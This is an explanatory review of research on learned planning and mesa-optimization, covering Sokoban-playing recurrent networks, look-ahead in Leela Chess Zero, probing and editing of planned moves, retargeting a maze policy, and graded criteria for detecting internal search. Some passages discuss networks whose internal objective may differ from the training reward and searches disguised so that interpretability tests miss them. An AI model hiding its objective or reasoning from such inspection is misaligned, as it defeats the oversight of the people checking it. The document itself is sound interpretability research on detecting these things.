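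Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on randomly generated levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The best-performing design, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the level, called channels. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers on that square and the eight around it. The third layer's output goes back to the first, and the three layers run three times before each move, for a total of nine updates in sequence. The maps also carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue earlier computation.

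Nobody gave the network the rules of the game or a procedure for trying out moves. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected. "Model-free" describes only the training, so the network may still learn a model of the game and use it to choose moves.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A network with a built-in component for simulating the results of its actions solved 84%, and one built around a standard planning calculation solved 56%. When trained with four boxes and tested with seven, the DRC network performed only 3.5% worse.

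Guez and colleagues took this kind of generalization as one sign of planning. They deliberately judged planning by behaviour, and asked how to describe a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly but worked differently inside. Under the definition used here, such a network would not be planning, so good performance on new levels is not enough to show that a network plans.

### Thinking steps

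Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network could use extra time, which would be another sign of internal search. At the start of a level, they made the trained network process the same picture for up to ten extra steps, during which its actions had no effect. This raised the success rate on levels of medium difficulty by about 5%, with no change in the number of parameters. A recurrent network without the map-like layout did not improve.

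Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC network and got a similar result. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

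The network sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a small circle without touching a box. Most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level, even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circles therefore seem to matter because of the time they take.

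Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These networks replaced many of the circling steps with waiting, and the total time spent circling or waiting stayed about the same.

None of this proves that the network plans. Information travels across the grid mostly from neighbour to neighbour, so extra steps might help even a network that doesn't plan by giving that information time to spread. Researchers had to examine the activations to find out whether the network was planning.

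### Reading the planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planned moves in a network of the same design. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, so it needed 160 parameters.

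These probes did far better than probes that received the layout of the level instead of the network's activations. When drawn as arrows on the grid, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, where choosing the nearest target tends to fail. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect probe and falls when a probe predicts moves that never happen or misses moves that do. The probe for boxes scored 86.4 and the probe for the player 72.3. The box probe predicted over 90% of box moves correctly even 50 steps before they happened.

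Bush and colleagues also gave their network five thinking steps, enough for 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the moves that the probes read from its activations came closer and closer to what it later did. In some levels, these moves first followed a short route that was impossible, then a longer one that worked. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target.

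Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose planned moves were easier to read also gained more from thinking steps. This suggests that the network uses the extra time to improve its plan, although both could have increased because the network was getting better in general.

### Changing the route

To test whether the network uses these planned moves, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into it. A probe recognizes each answer by multiplying the 32 activations *g* on a square by a list of 32 weights *w*. Adding those weights to the activations makes the square look as though the network had planned that move:

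$$g' = g + w$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could move one box to a target by a short or a long path. Without intervention, the network took the short path. The researchers then marked the squares on the short path as "never" and marked the first move of the long one. The network had to work out the rest of the long path. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long path.

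| Layer changed | Player takes the long path | With random changes | Box takes the long path | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were about as large as the real ones, and they sometimes sent the player or the box the long way too. The real changes did this much more often, so the result is not fully explained by the idea that any disturbance can make the network avoid its usual path.

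Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change one planned move at a time in 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. Changes to the box plan had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, and changes to the player's plan in only 7.1%. Changes to the box plan seemed to fail when the new move would obviously ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when the target was elsewhere. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but only 20.7% for the player.

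The network may resist bad moves because it checks where they lead. But the researchers changed only one square, and the activations on other squares still encoded the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradiction may have caused some of the failures.

### How the network builds a route

In their next study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's weights and found that they no longer needed probes. The three layers have 96 channels, and 59 carry planned moves, which the researchers call path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box right when it is on that square.

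Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and other, long-term channels hold later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second move stays in a long-term channel until the first has happened.

To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels carried over from the previous step. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. By the more generous standard, changing the path channels directly steered the network in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the player, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% using probes.

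The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route for a box:

1. It marks a few possible moves next to the box and next to the target.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. It extends a straight line more strongly than a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path from growing through them.
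4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few moves. Another path can then grow from an earlier square.
5. Where moves in different directions compete for the same square, each one suppresses the others, and the strongest survives.

During the fourth step in a 20 × 20 level, the path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, then turned at a wall and hit another wall. The negative numbers at that second wall spread back along the path and weakened the moves at the junction. A path in the other direction then grew until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive instead, the first path remained, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

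The researchers tested the last step in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes initially appeared with almost equal strength. Within two steps, the down-first route had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes remained.

The network had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, and long paths tended to fade on larger ones. If this account is right, strengthening the weights that extend paths should reduce the fading. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level.

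### Is this a search?

A search needs candidates, a way to evaluate them and a way to select one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They found no activations that represented a plan's value. The network also did not need more thinking steps on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

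The 2025 study provides much stronger evidence of a search, but not for every part of it.

| Part of a search | What the researchers showed | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Two routes for one box can be active at once, and a new route can replace a blocked one | That the network usually completes several plans before choosing |
| Predicting consequences | The weights between path channels encode how a push changes a box's position | A full model of the game |
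| Evaluation | Obstacles weaken the routes that lead to them, and removing this effect leaves an impossible route in place | A score for a whole plan |
| Selection | Routes suppress each other, and removing the connections responsible leaves both active | That the network compares the total value of each plan |

The network does plan in the sense used here, because it works out where different routes lead and drops the ones that fail before it moves. Evaluation is the weakest part of the case for search, because the path channels do not record how long a route is. When a short and a long route both reach the target, the network usually takes the short one because it finishes that route first and then suppresses the other, not because it compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

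Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the network as a mesa-optimizer. They point to its internal planning process and argue that the strength of the path channels works as a learned value function, an estimate of how good each move is. This strength depends on targets and obstacles, spreads along each route, and determines which of the competing moves the network makes. Unlike the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, it does not account for a plan's length. The researchers consider this difference harmless, since the network tends to choose short routes anyway.

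Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "model organism" of mesa-optimization. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study because it is convenient and they hope the results will apply to other species. In the slides for their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they say they aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They describe their finding more cautiously, as "sort of a value function".

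The evidence for an internal objective is weaker than the evidence for planning. The network's activations favour moves that connect boxes to targets, but this may result from many local rules about targets, walls and neighbouring squares. Whether such rules count as an objective depends on how explicitly a mesa-optimizer must represent its objective. The research also hasn't shown this network pursuing a harmful goal that training failed to remove.

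### How far the Sokoban results extend

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starting points and found the same main mechanisms in them, including the weights that extend paths and the competition between routes. These mechanisms are therefore not an accident of one training run.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network without loops. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban suits the DRC design unusually well because each push affects only nearby squares and the network has a set of numbers for each square.

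The studies of the network's internals are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-authored all of them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. The agents were not told what Bush and colleagues had found and could not use the internet. On average, they rediscovered 75.8% of 11 findings from the original study. They were better at finding planned moves with probes than at changing the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The study adds only a little support for the earlier results, because it was a test of the AI agents and Chung had also worked on the original study.

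### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead internally when it runs without the search program.

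"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used chess puzzles with one clearly best line of play, in which the first move is hard to judge without considering what follows. The experiments used activation patching to replace the network's activations on one square at a time. Replacing the activations on squares to which pieces would move later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. For instance, if a knight sacrifice works only because of a rook move two turns later, changing the activations on the rook's destination could make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice.

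Jenner and colleagues conclude that some form of look-ahead is important in many such positions, but they don't know exactly how it works. They also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Following one good line to its end doesn't count as search, and neither did tracing the single path back from the target in the star-graph puzzles. Because they picked puzzles likely to require look-ahead, their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions.

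*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play, as a search would. But how far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position, so a single number for its planning depth would be misleading.

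Looking ahead does not guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network loses track of the correct solution before it gives its answer, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked but been overridden. The paper concludes, in its full title, that learned priors override look-ahead. A chess player can make the same mistake by calculating that a queen sacrifice wins, then rejecting it because giving away a queen is usually bad. A researcher who saw only the final move might conclude that the network had not looked ahead.

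### Strong play without a search program

The opposite mistake is to infer search from strong play. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million chess games. It learned to predict how Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, evaluated the possible moves in each position. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and chooses the highest-rated one, without a search program. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

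This network learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching, but the network itself does not necessarily search. It may have learned to recognize features that usually go with a good evaluation, such as an exposed opposing king. It would then benefit from Stockfish's calculations without doing similar ones. Guez and colleagues raised a similar case, in which a network imitates a planner.

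The words "without search" in the title mean only that no separate program tries out moves for the network. The transformer could still look ahead in its activations, as Leela's network does in some positions. It could have reached its high rating with or without looking ahead, so researchers would need to test its activations to find out, as they have done with Leela and the Sokoban networks.

### A small network with a long plan

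The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters. Qwen 3-32B has about 25,000 times as many, but nobody has described planning in a language model of that size in as much detail.

Only about 35% of the network's 1.29 million parameters are in the part that plans. A version with one layer instead of three has 297,600 fewer parameters, or 148,800 for each missing layer, so the three layers that hold and extend the plan have about 446,000. Most of the rest, about 0.8 million, turn the finished activations into a choice of move. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a much simpler readout, which chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The new version could also run on larger grids and solve many levels with more boxes than the network had trained on.

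More parameters did not always lead to better play. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without loops that had 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC network. After the same amount of training, it solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, while the DRC network solved 76.6%. The larger network could not rerun its layers to improve its plan or carry unfinished computation over to the next move.

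But size can help when the design stays similar. Guez and colleagues compared a network that runs three layers three times with one that runs nine different layers once. Both perform nine layer updates before a move, but the second has about 70% more parameters, if each extra layer is as large as those in the later network. When trained on medium-difficulty levels, the nine-layer network learned more slowly at first but finished slightly ahead, solving 94% of levels against 91.5%. A single layer run nine times did worse than both. The network seems to need enough different layers to carry out its procedure and enough repetitions to finish it.

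In another comparison, Guez and colleagues trained two networks on only 10,000 levels, one with three layers run three times and one with a single layer run once. The larger network did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, and the smaller one did 33.5% worse. The larger network generalized better even though one might expect its extra parameters to make it memorize more. However, it also did more computation because it ran its layers three times instead of once, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra parameters.

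The small transformer that learned to trace only three connections in a star graph had 1.6 million parameters, slightly more than the Sokoban network. A probe could predict the Sokoban network's box moves 50 steps ahead, but those 50 steps do not measure the same thing as the transformer's three connections. Many of the steps may lie along a corridor with no decision to make, and the Sokoban network can build its plan over several moves. It also starts with a grid that shows which squares are adjacent, while the transformer has to find the connections in a shuffled list.

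The training also differed. The transformer got puzzles of a single depth and no reward for a partial solution, while the Sokoban levels varied in difficulty and the network earned a point for each box it put on a target. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on many more. They think a large, varied set works as a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the network for harder ones.

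Researchers also know more about planning in the Sokoban network because the network is easy to study. They could inspect all 96 channels by hand, compare each one with a map of the level, and check the planned moves against the rules of a simple game. In a large language model, a plan might involve thousands of features and there is no such map for comparison, so the lack of an equally detailed account is not evidence that language models plan less.

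## Candidate measures of mesa-optimization compared

The Sokoban network plans, but whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition, which researchers dispute. Some apply the term only to networks that search, while others also apply it to networks that learn or steer without comparing options.

### Search, steering and learning

The narrow definition comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who require a search for options that score high on an internally represented objective. Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that search matters because when a model selects from a large set of options by some criterion, so much selection goes into satisfying the criterion that it becomes a kind of objective. But he and his colleagues acknowledged that this was an assumption, and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

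The argument is weaker if the network compares only a few options. In the comments on John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic points out that no AI system could compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, but that a system might plausibly think of ten and choose the best. Narrowing 10¹⁰⁰ plans to ten means halving the number about 329 times, while choosing one of the ten takes little more than three. Nearly all of the selection would then happen before the network applied the criterion.

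Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the narrow definition leaves out an important kind of optimizer. A selection process can try many options and keep the best, but a controller gets only one attempt and has to steer as it goes. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. The narrow definition would then exclude it, however reliably it hits the target. Demski thinks a learned controller, which he later called a mesa-controller, could also be badly misaligned, although it would not plan a betrayal in advance.

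Another broad definition counts networks that have learned to learn as mesa-optimizers. Matt Botvinick's group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks, such as finding which of several options gives the highest reward when the best option changes between episodes. After the researchers froze the parameters, the networks still improved within each episode because they kept track of results in their activations. In 2020 some users of the forum LessWrong took this as a clear case of mesa-optimization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any good policy for such a task has to depend on earlier results, so the improvement was not evidence of search. A network could achieve it with a rule such as "usually pick whatever has given the highest reward recently".

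von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, made a more specific claim. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences, and proposed that the networks fit a small prediction rule to each sequence as they process it. If the rule multiplies the current item *s* by Φ, the best rule is the one that minimizes the total error so far:

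$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and Φ starts at 0. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, changes Φ a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, Φ rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, which gives a prediction of 8 for the next number. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such step in its activations, without changing the network's own parameters.

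Their proof requires each position in the network to hold both the current item and the one before it. In trained transformers, a linear probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output for item 50. This fits the theory, but many other methods of prediction would also need the previous item. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), an earlier paper led by von Oswald, also called this process mesa-optimization. The post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that two papers on the idea don't provide convincing evidence for it.

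If von Oswald and colleagues are right, a network can be a mesa-optimizer without planning, since it adjusts a prediction rule and does not work out the consequences of any action. It is also debatable whether the network represents its objective. The layer in the proof computes the change to Φ but never the total error *L*, so the objective is present only in that change.

A measure of mesa-optimization in the narrow sense should distinguish a network that chooses actions by planning from one that only behaves as if it plans.

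### A planner and a lookup table

Suppose a planner runs through mazes with three forks in a row. The forks lead to eight endings, one of which has food. Before moving, the planner checks the endings one by one on an internal map until it finds the food, then takes the route there.

A second network copies the planner with a lookup table that stores which way the planner turned at each fork in each of 10,000 mazes. The network identifies the maze, looks up the turn and makes it. A variant of this network stores whole routes and keeps the current route active as it moves.

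### Scoring behaviour

The easiest measures to apply treat the network as a closed box. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score behaviour by how well a goal predicts it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

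Here π is the system's actual behaviour, *U* is the goal, and *D* is a decision with *n_D* options in situation *S*. π_β is the behaviour we would expect if the system pursued *U* with competence β. If β is 0, we would expect random choices, and as β grows, we would expect the best option more often. The formula uses the β that best predicts the actual behaviour, then subtracts the result of predicting at random.

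In their example, a mouse goes towards cheese placed on its left or right 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, which gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

In the maze, the planner makes three correct choices, each between two options, and scores 3 × 0.693, or 2.08. The lookup table makes the same choices and also scores 2.08.

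Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's moves instead. In their grid world, a "device" reacts to its last move and the square in front of it, while an "agent" heads for one of four balloons, with occasional errors. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where *M_g* and *M_d* are the probabilities of the observed moves under the agent and device explanations. When the system went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times more likely. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was far better. But this calculation also uses only the moves, so it gives the same answer for the planner and for its copy.

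Orseau and colleagues are open about this. They describe the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as entirely reactive when it plays without its search program, yet "it wants to win" is still a much simpler description of it than a list of its weights. Their probability is about which description suits an observer. (The signs of look-ahead in Leela's chess network are a reason not to assume that such a network only reacts.)

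New mazes separate the planner from the lookup table, which has no entries for them and can only guess. The table's MEG score falls to 0, while the planner's stays at 2.08. A table covering every possible maze would pass this test, but if 40 squares can each be wall or floor, it would have to cover over a trillion layouts. A network with a million parameters can store only 3.6 million bits, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. So if a small network succeeds in mazes drawn at random from all the possible layouts, it can't be using a complete table, though it may still be using a shortcut such as following the smell of food.

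MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can also get a low behavioural score because nobody thought to measure the goal it was pursuing. The score depends on the difficulty of the task as well. When they made more squares count as the goal in a small grid world, the score of the best policy for that goal fell, because more policies would succeed by accident.

### Improvement from extra computation

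A researcher can measure the benefit of extra computation by varying the number of thinking steps and plotting the success rate. A planner that checks one of the eight endings, then guesses among the rest if it hasn't found the food, reaches the food 25% of the time. After checking three endings it succeeds 50% of the time, and after seven it always does. The lookup table succeeds as soon as it finds its entry, and more time does not help.

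However, a network that went through its table row by row would also improve with time, until it reached the right row. So would a network that repeatedly corrects a Sudoku grid, or one that fits a prediction rule by gradient descent, and none of these has to plan. The measure can also miss a network that does plan. A network that checks all eight endings in parallel needs only one pass, and one that has already finished its search will not improve with more time.

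Finding out why the extra time is needed is more informative. Adding a fourth fork doubles the number of endings, so a planner that checks them one at a time should need about twice as long. The time to search a table depends instead on how many rows it has. In a similar comparison with A*, the Sokoban network showed no such pattern, so it probably does not check positions one by one.

### Decoding future states

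A linear probe can test whether a network at the first fork in a maze already represents the third turn it will take. The score is the probe's accuracy on mazes it was not trained on, compared with the accuracy of a probe given only the picture of the maze.

This distinguishes the planner from the table of single turns. At the first fork, the table's active entry is just "left" or "right", so the probe can't find the third turn in it. But the variant that stores whole routes passes as easily as the planner, because its active entry includes the third turn.

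A better target for the probe is the outcome of a route that the network rejects. The planner may have found a wall at the end of the left branch before it chose the right branch. The table of whole routes has no information about the left branch beyond what is in the picture. Even so, decoding the outcome does not by itself show that the network uses it.

### Editing the plan

Editing the plan that a network represents can show whether the network uses it. A researcher changes the planned third turn from left to right, records how often the network then turns right, and subtracts how often it turns right after random changes of the same size. Bush and colleagues used random changes like these in Sokoban.

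The table of whole routes also passes this test, because it follows whatever route is active. It may even score higher than the planner if the planner recalculates its route after every move, since the planner would then detect that the edited turn leads to a wall and restore the original one. A low score can therefore result from having no plan or from checking the plan carefully.

Editing a predicted outcome avoids this problem. Suppose two routes lead to food and the planner is about to take the shorter one. The researcher changes its internal map so that this route seems to end in a wall. The planner should switch to the other route, but the table should not, because its stored route doesn't depend on what lies at the end. If the network makes this switch in mazes it wasn't trained on, its choice depends on its predictions of where the routes lead.

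### Swapping the objective

None of these tests shows what the network's objective is. Retargeting tests this by replacing the represented objective and checking whether the network competently pursues the new one. Wentworth proposed it as a way to make AI systems safe. Researchers would find the system's internal search process and its concept of what people want, then direct the search at that concept. He assumes that advanced systems will contain both.

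Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried something similar on a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese.

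They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network's most likely move at that square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could also often send the network to a new part of the maze by raising just one of 32,768 activations.

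They could only partly control the network. They measured their control by the average probability of each move on the direct path to the chosen square, using a geometric mean so that the measure did not depend on the path's length. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At these values, the network would follow the direct path to a square ten moves away only 1.3% or 2.6% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

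These edits changed where the network represented the cheese, which is not quite the same as changing what it pursued. A network that represents the cheese in a new place and one that no longer pursues cheese may both move to the same square. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would leave the network's map unchanged and switch its goal from cheese to another object on that map, such as a key.

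The planner passes this stricter test if it has a separate standard for a good ending. If "water" replaces "food" in that standard, the planner checks the same endings and picks a different one. Neither lookup table has such a standard to replace. A larger table with separate entries for food and water would pass, but it would fail for any objective it had not stored.

A system can be retargeted even if it doesn't search. Most thermostats represent a target temperature and will bring a room to a new one when someone changes the setting, but they don't compare plans. Similarly, a controller that follows the smell of food through a maze could follow the smell of water just as well without planning a route. The test therefore needs mazes where the route to the new target first leads away from it.

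A network may also fail even though it does search. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that speeds up its search with specialized rules for judging whether a position is winning. These rules would be of little use for a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a target is a useful estimate whatever the target is. How well a network performs after retargeting thus depends partly on how many of its shortcuts don't depend on the goal.

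### Graded criteria

A researcher can combine the most informative versions of these tests into a series of criteria, applied in mazes that the network has never seen:

| | What researchers have to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network succeeds in far more mazes than it could store | It is not using a complete table |
| 2 | Before acting, it represents the outcomes of at least two possible actions | It has the information it needs to compare them |
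| 3 | Changing one of these outcomes changes its choice as predicted | It plans |
| 4 | Changing the standard it applies to outcomes changes its choice, while the predicted outcomes stay the same | It is a mesa-optimizer in the narrow sense |
| 5 | It competently pursues a new objective, including by indirect routes | Its objective is separate from the rest of its procedure |

The first three criteria together establish planning. Mesa-optimization also requires the fourth, a represented standard by which the network chooses between the options. If a network meets these four, meeting the fifth is strong evidence of mesa-optimization, but it isn't necessary, because training may build the objective into every part of the search. Improvement with extra computation is not on the list because too many other processes produce it and some planners don't need it.

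The Sokoban network meets the first three criteria. It meets the fourth only if the strength of its path channels counts as a standard for judging outcomes. The network that Mini and colleagues studied partly meets the fifth, but they did not test whether it compares routes, so it may be closer to a thermostat than a planner.

### Search that no probe recognizes

Most of these criteria require researchers to find something inside the network, and they may not know what to look for. A network could spread its search over thousands of activations, represent several routes in the same numbers, or compare routes in a way that resembles no known algorithm. Such a network would fail the second criterion even though it plans. This worry is realistic, because Mini and colleagues missed some of the ways their network used the position of the cheese, even in a simple maze.

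One reply is that some tests do not require researchers to know how the network represents anything. For example, they can patch a whole layer's activations between two mazes that differ only in where the left path leads. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to apply their score to goals defined over a network's internal activations, and an algorithm could search for such goals automatically. Such methods can show that the network's choice depends on where a path leads, but not whether it compares several paths.

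Researchers can also measure how often their tests fail. They could build networks that contain a search, disguise it by mixing up the activations, and count how many of the searches the tests detect. Suppose the tests detect 90% of them and give a false alarm in 5% of networks without one. If a new network has a 50% chance of containing a search, a negative result lowers this to about 10%. If the tests detect only 30%, a negative result lowers it only to about 42%. These estimates would be too low if the searches that arise in training are harder to recognize than the ones researchers build.

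If any computation might be a search in disguise, calling a network a mesa-optimizer predicts nothing about it. Anyone who objects that a search may be hidden should therefore be able to name a result that would count against one. For example, the network might keep taking a route to food after every sign of the food has disappeared from its activations.

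## Testing whether training conditions predict planning in networks

Experimenters can use criteria like those above to score networks trained under different conditions. Bush and colleagues, who found the Sokoban network's planned moves, leave it to future work to study how architecture and environment affect the emergence of planning.

### Payoff, discoverability and realized planning

A correlation between habitat and brain size mixes three quantities that an experiment can separate. The payoff of planning is how much more reward a planner earns in an environment than an agent that doesn't plan. Discoverability is how easily training or evolution can produce a planner. Realized planning is how much the trained network or evolved animal actually plans.

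Researchers often assume that planning increases reward in a task without calculating whether it does. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, examined the "two-step task", psychologists' standard test of whether people make model-based choices. Each first choice leads to one of two places 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. Both places offer two options, and each option's chance of giving a reward drifts between 25% and 75%. Kool and colleagues simulated agents that mixed model-based and model-free values in different proportions, and used regression to estimate how much the model-based share increased their reward. The effect was close to zero for every combination of the agents' other settings. The task can show whether people plan, but it would be a poor choice of environment for rewarding planning.

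A strategy can become easier to discover while its payoff stays the same. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task where a network must apply *k* functions one after another. It proves that a broad class of learning methods, if they see only the final answers, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with *k*. If training starts with short chains and doubles their length at each stage, a transformer can learn the task from far fewer examples. The task isn't planning, because it involves no choice between actions, but the failure to discover deep strategies in star graphs looks similar.

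Networks with the same payoff can also behave differently. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied agents that choose repeatedly between an option whose reward is always 0 and one whose average reward is usually negative but varies between episodes. Trying the uncertain option is worthwhile only if the episode is long enough and the rewards aren't too noisy. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best amount of exploration for each condition and trained 400 networks across the same conditions. The networks' behaviour mostly matched the calculation. But when they trained 1,000 networks in a condition where exploring was only just worthwhile, some explored and others never did, even though the networks differed only in their random starting points.

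### When planning helps prey escape

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) calculated how much a simulated prey animal benefits from planning. The prey has to cross a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety while a predator hunts it. The predator is on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chases the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moves at random. The prey knows the map and the predator's habits, but not always where the predator is.

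Before each move, the prey simulates 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 future states. Safety is at least 14 moves away, but even 5,000 states cover only about six moves if the prey considers all four directions each time. For comparison, a second prey acts by habit: it picks a complete path that once brought the planning prey to safety, preferring paths that have earned more reward, and follows it whatever the predator does.

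Mugan and MacIver varied how far the prey could see in open water, from one to five cells ahead. The farther the prey could see, the more its survival rate rose when it simulated more states. But at every visual range, acting from habit worked about as well as planning with 5,000 states, because successful paths tended to follow the edges of the grid.

They then removed the limit on visual range and added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. They measured clutter by its entropy, which depends on the proportion *r* of blocked cells:

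$$H = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

| Entropy | Blocked cells | Benefit of simulating more states | Habit compared with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | Up to 5% | Small | No clear difference |
| 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Largest | Clearly worse |
| 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | Small | No clear difference |

With moderate clutter, the prey could hide behind obstacles and choose among several routes, and the best route depended on what the predator did. With few or many obstacles, the successful paths were much alike. Mugan and MacIver also limited the prey's view to one, three or five cells in the environments with the most varied escape routes. Planning then did no better than habit had with an unrestricted view. They suggest that planning became more useful when vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about 100 times as far as in water.

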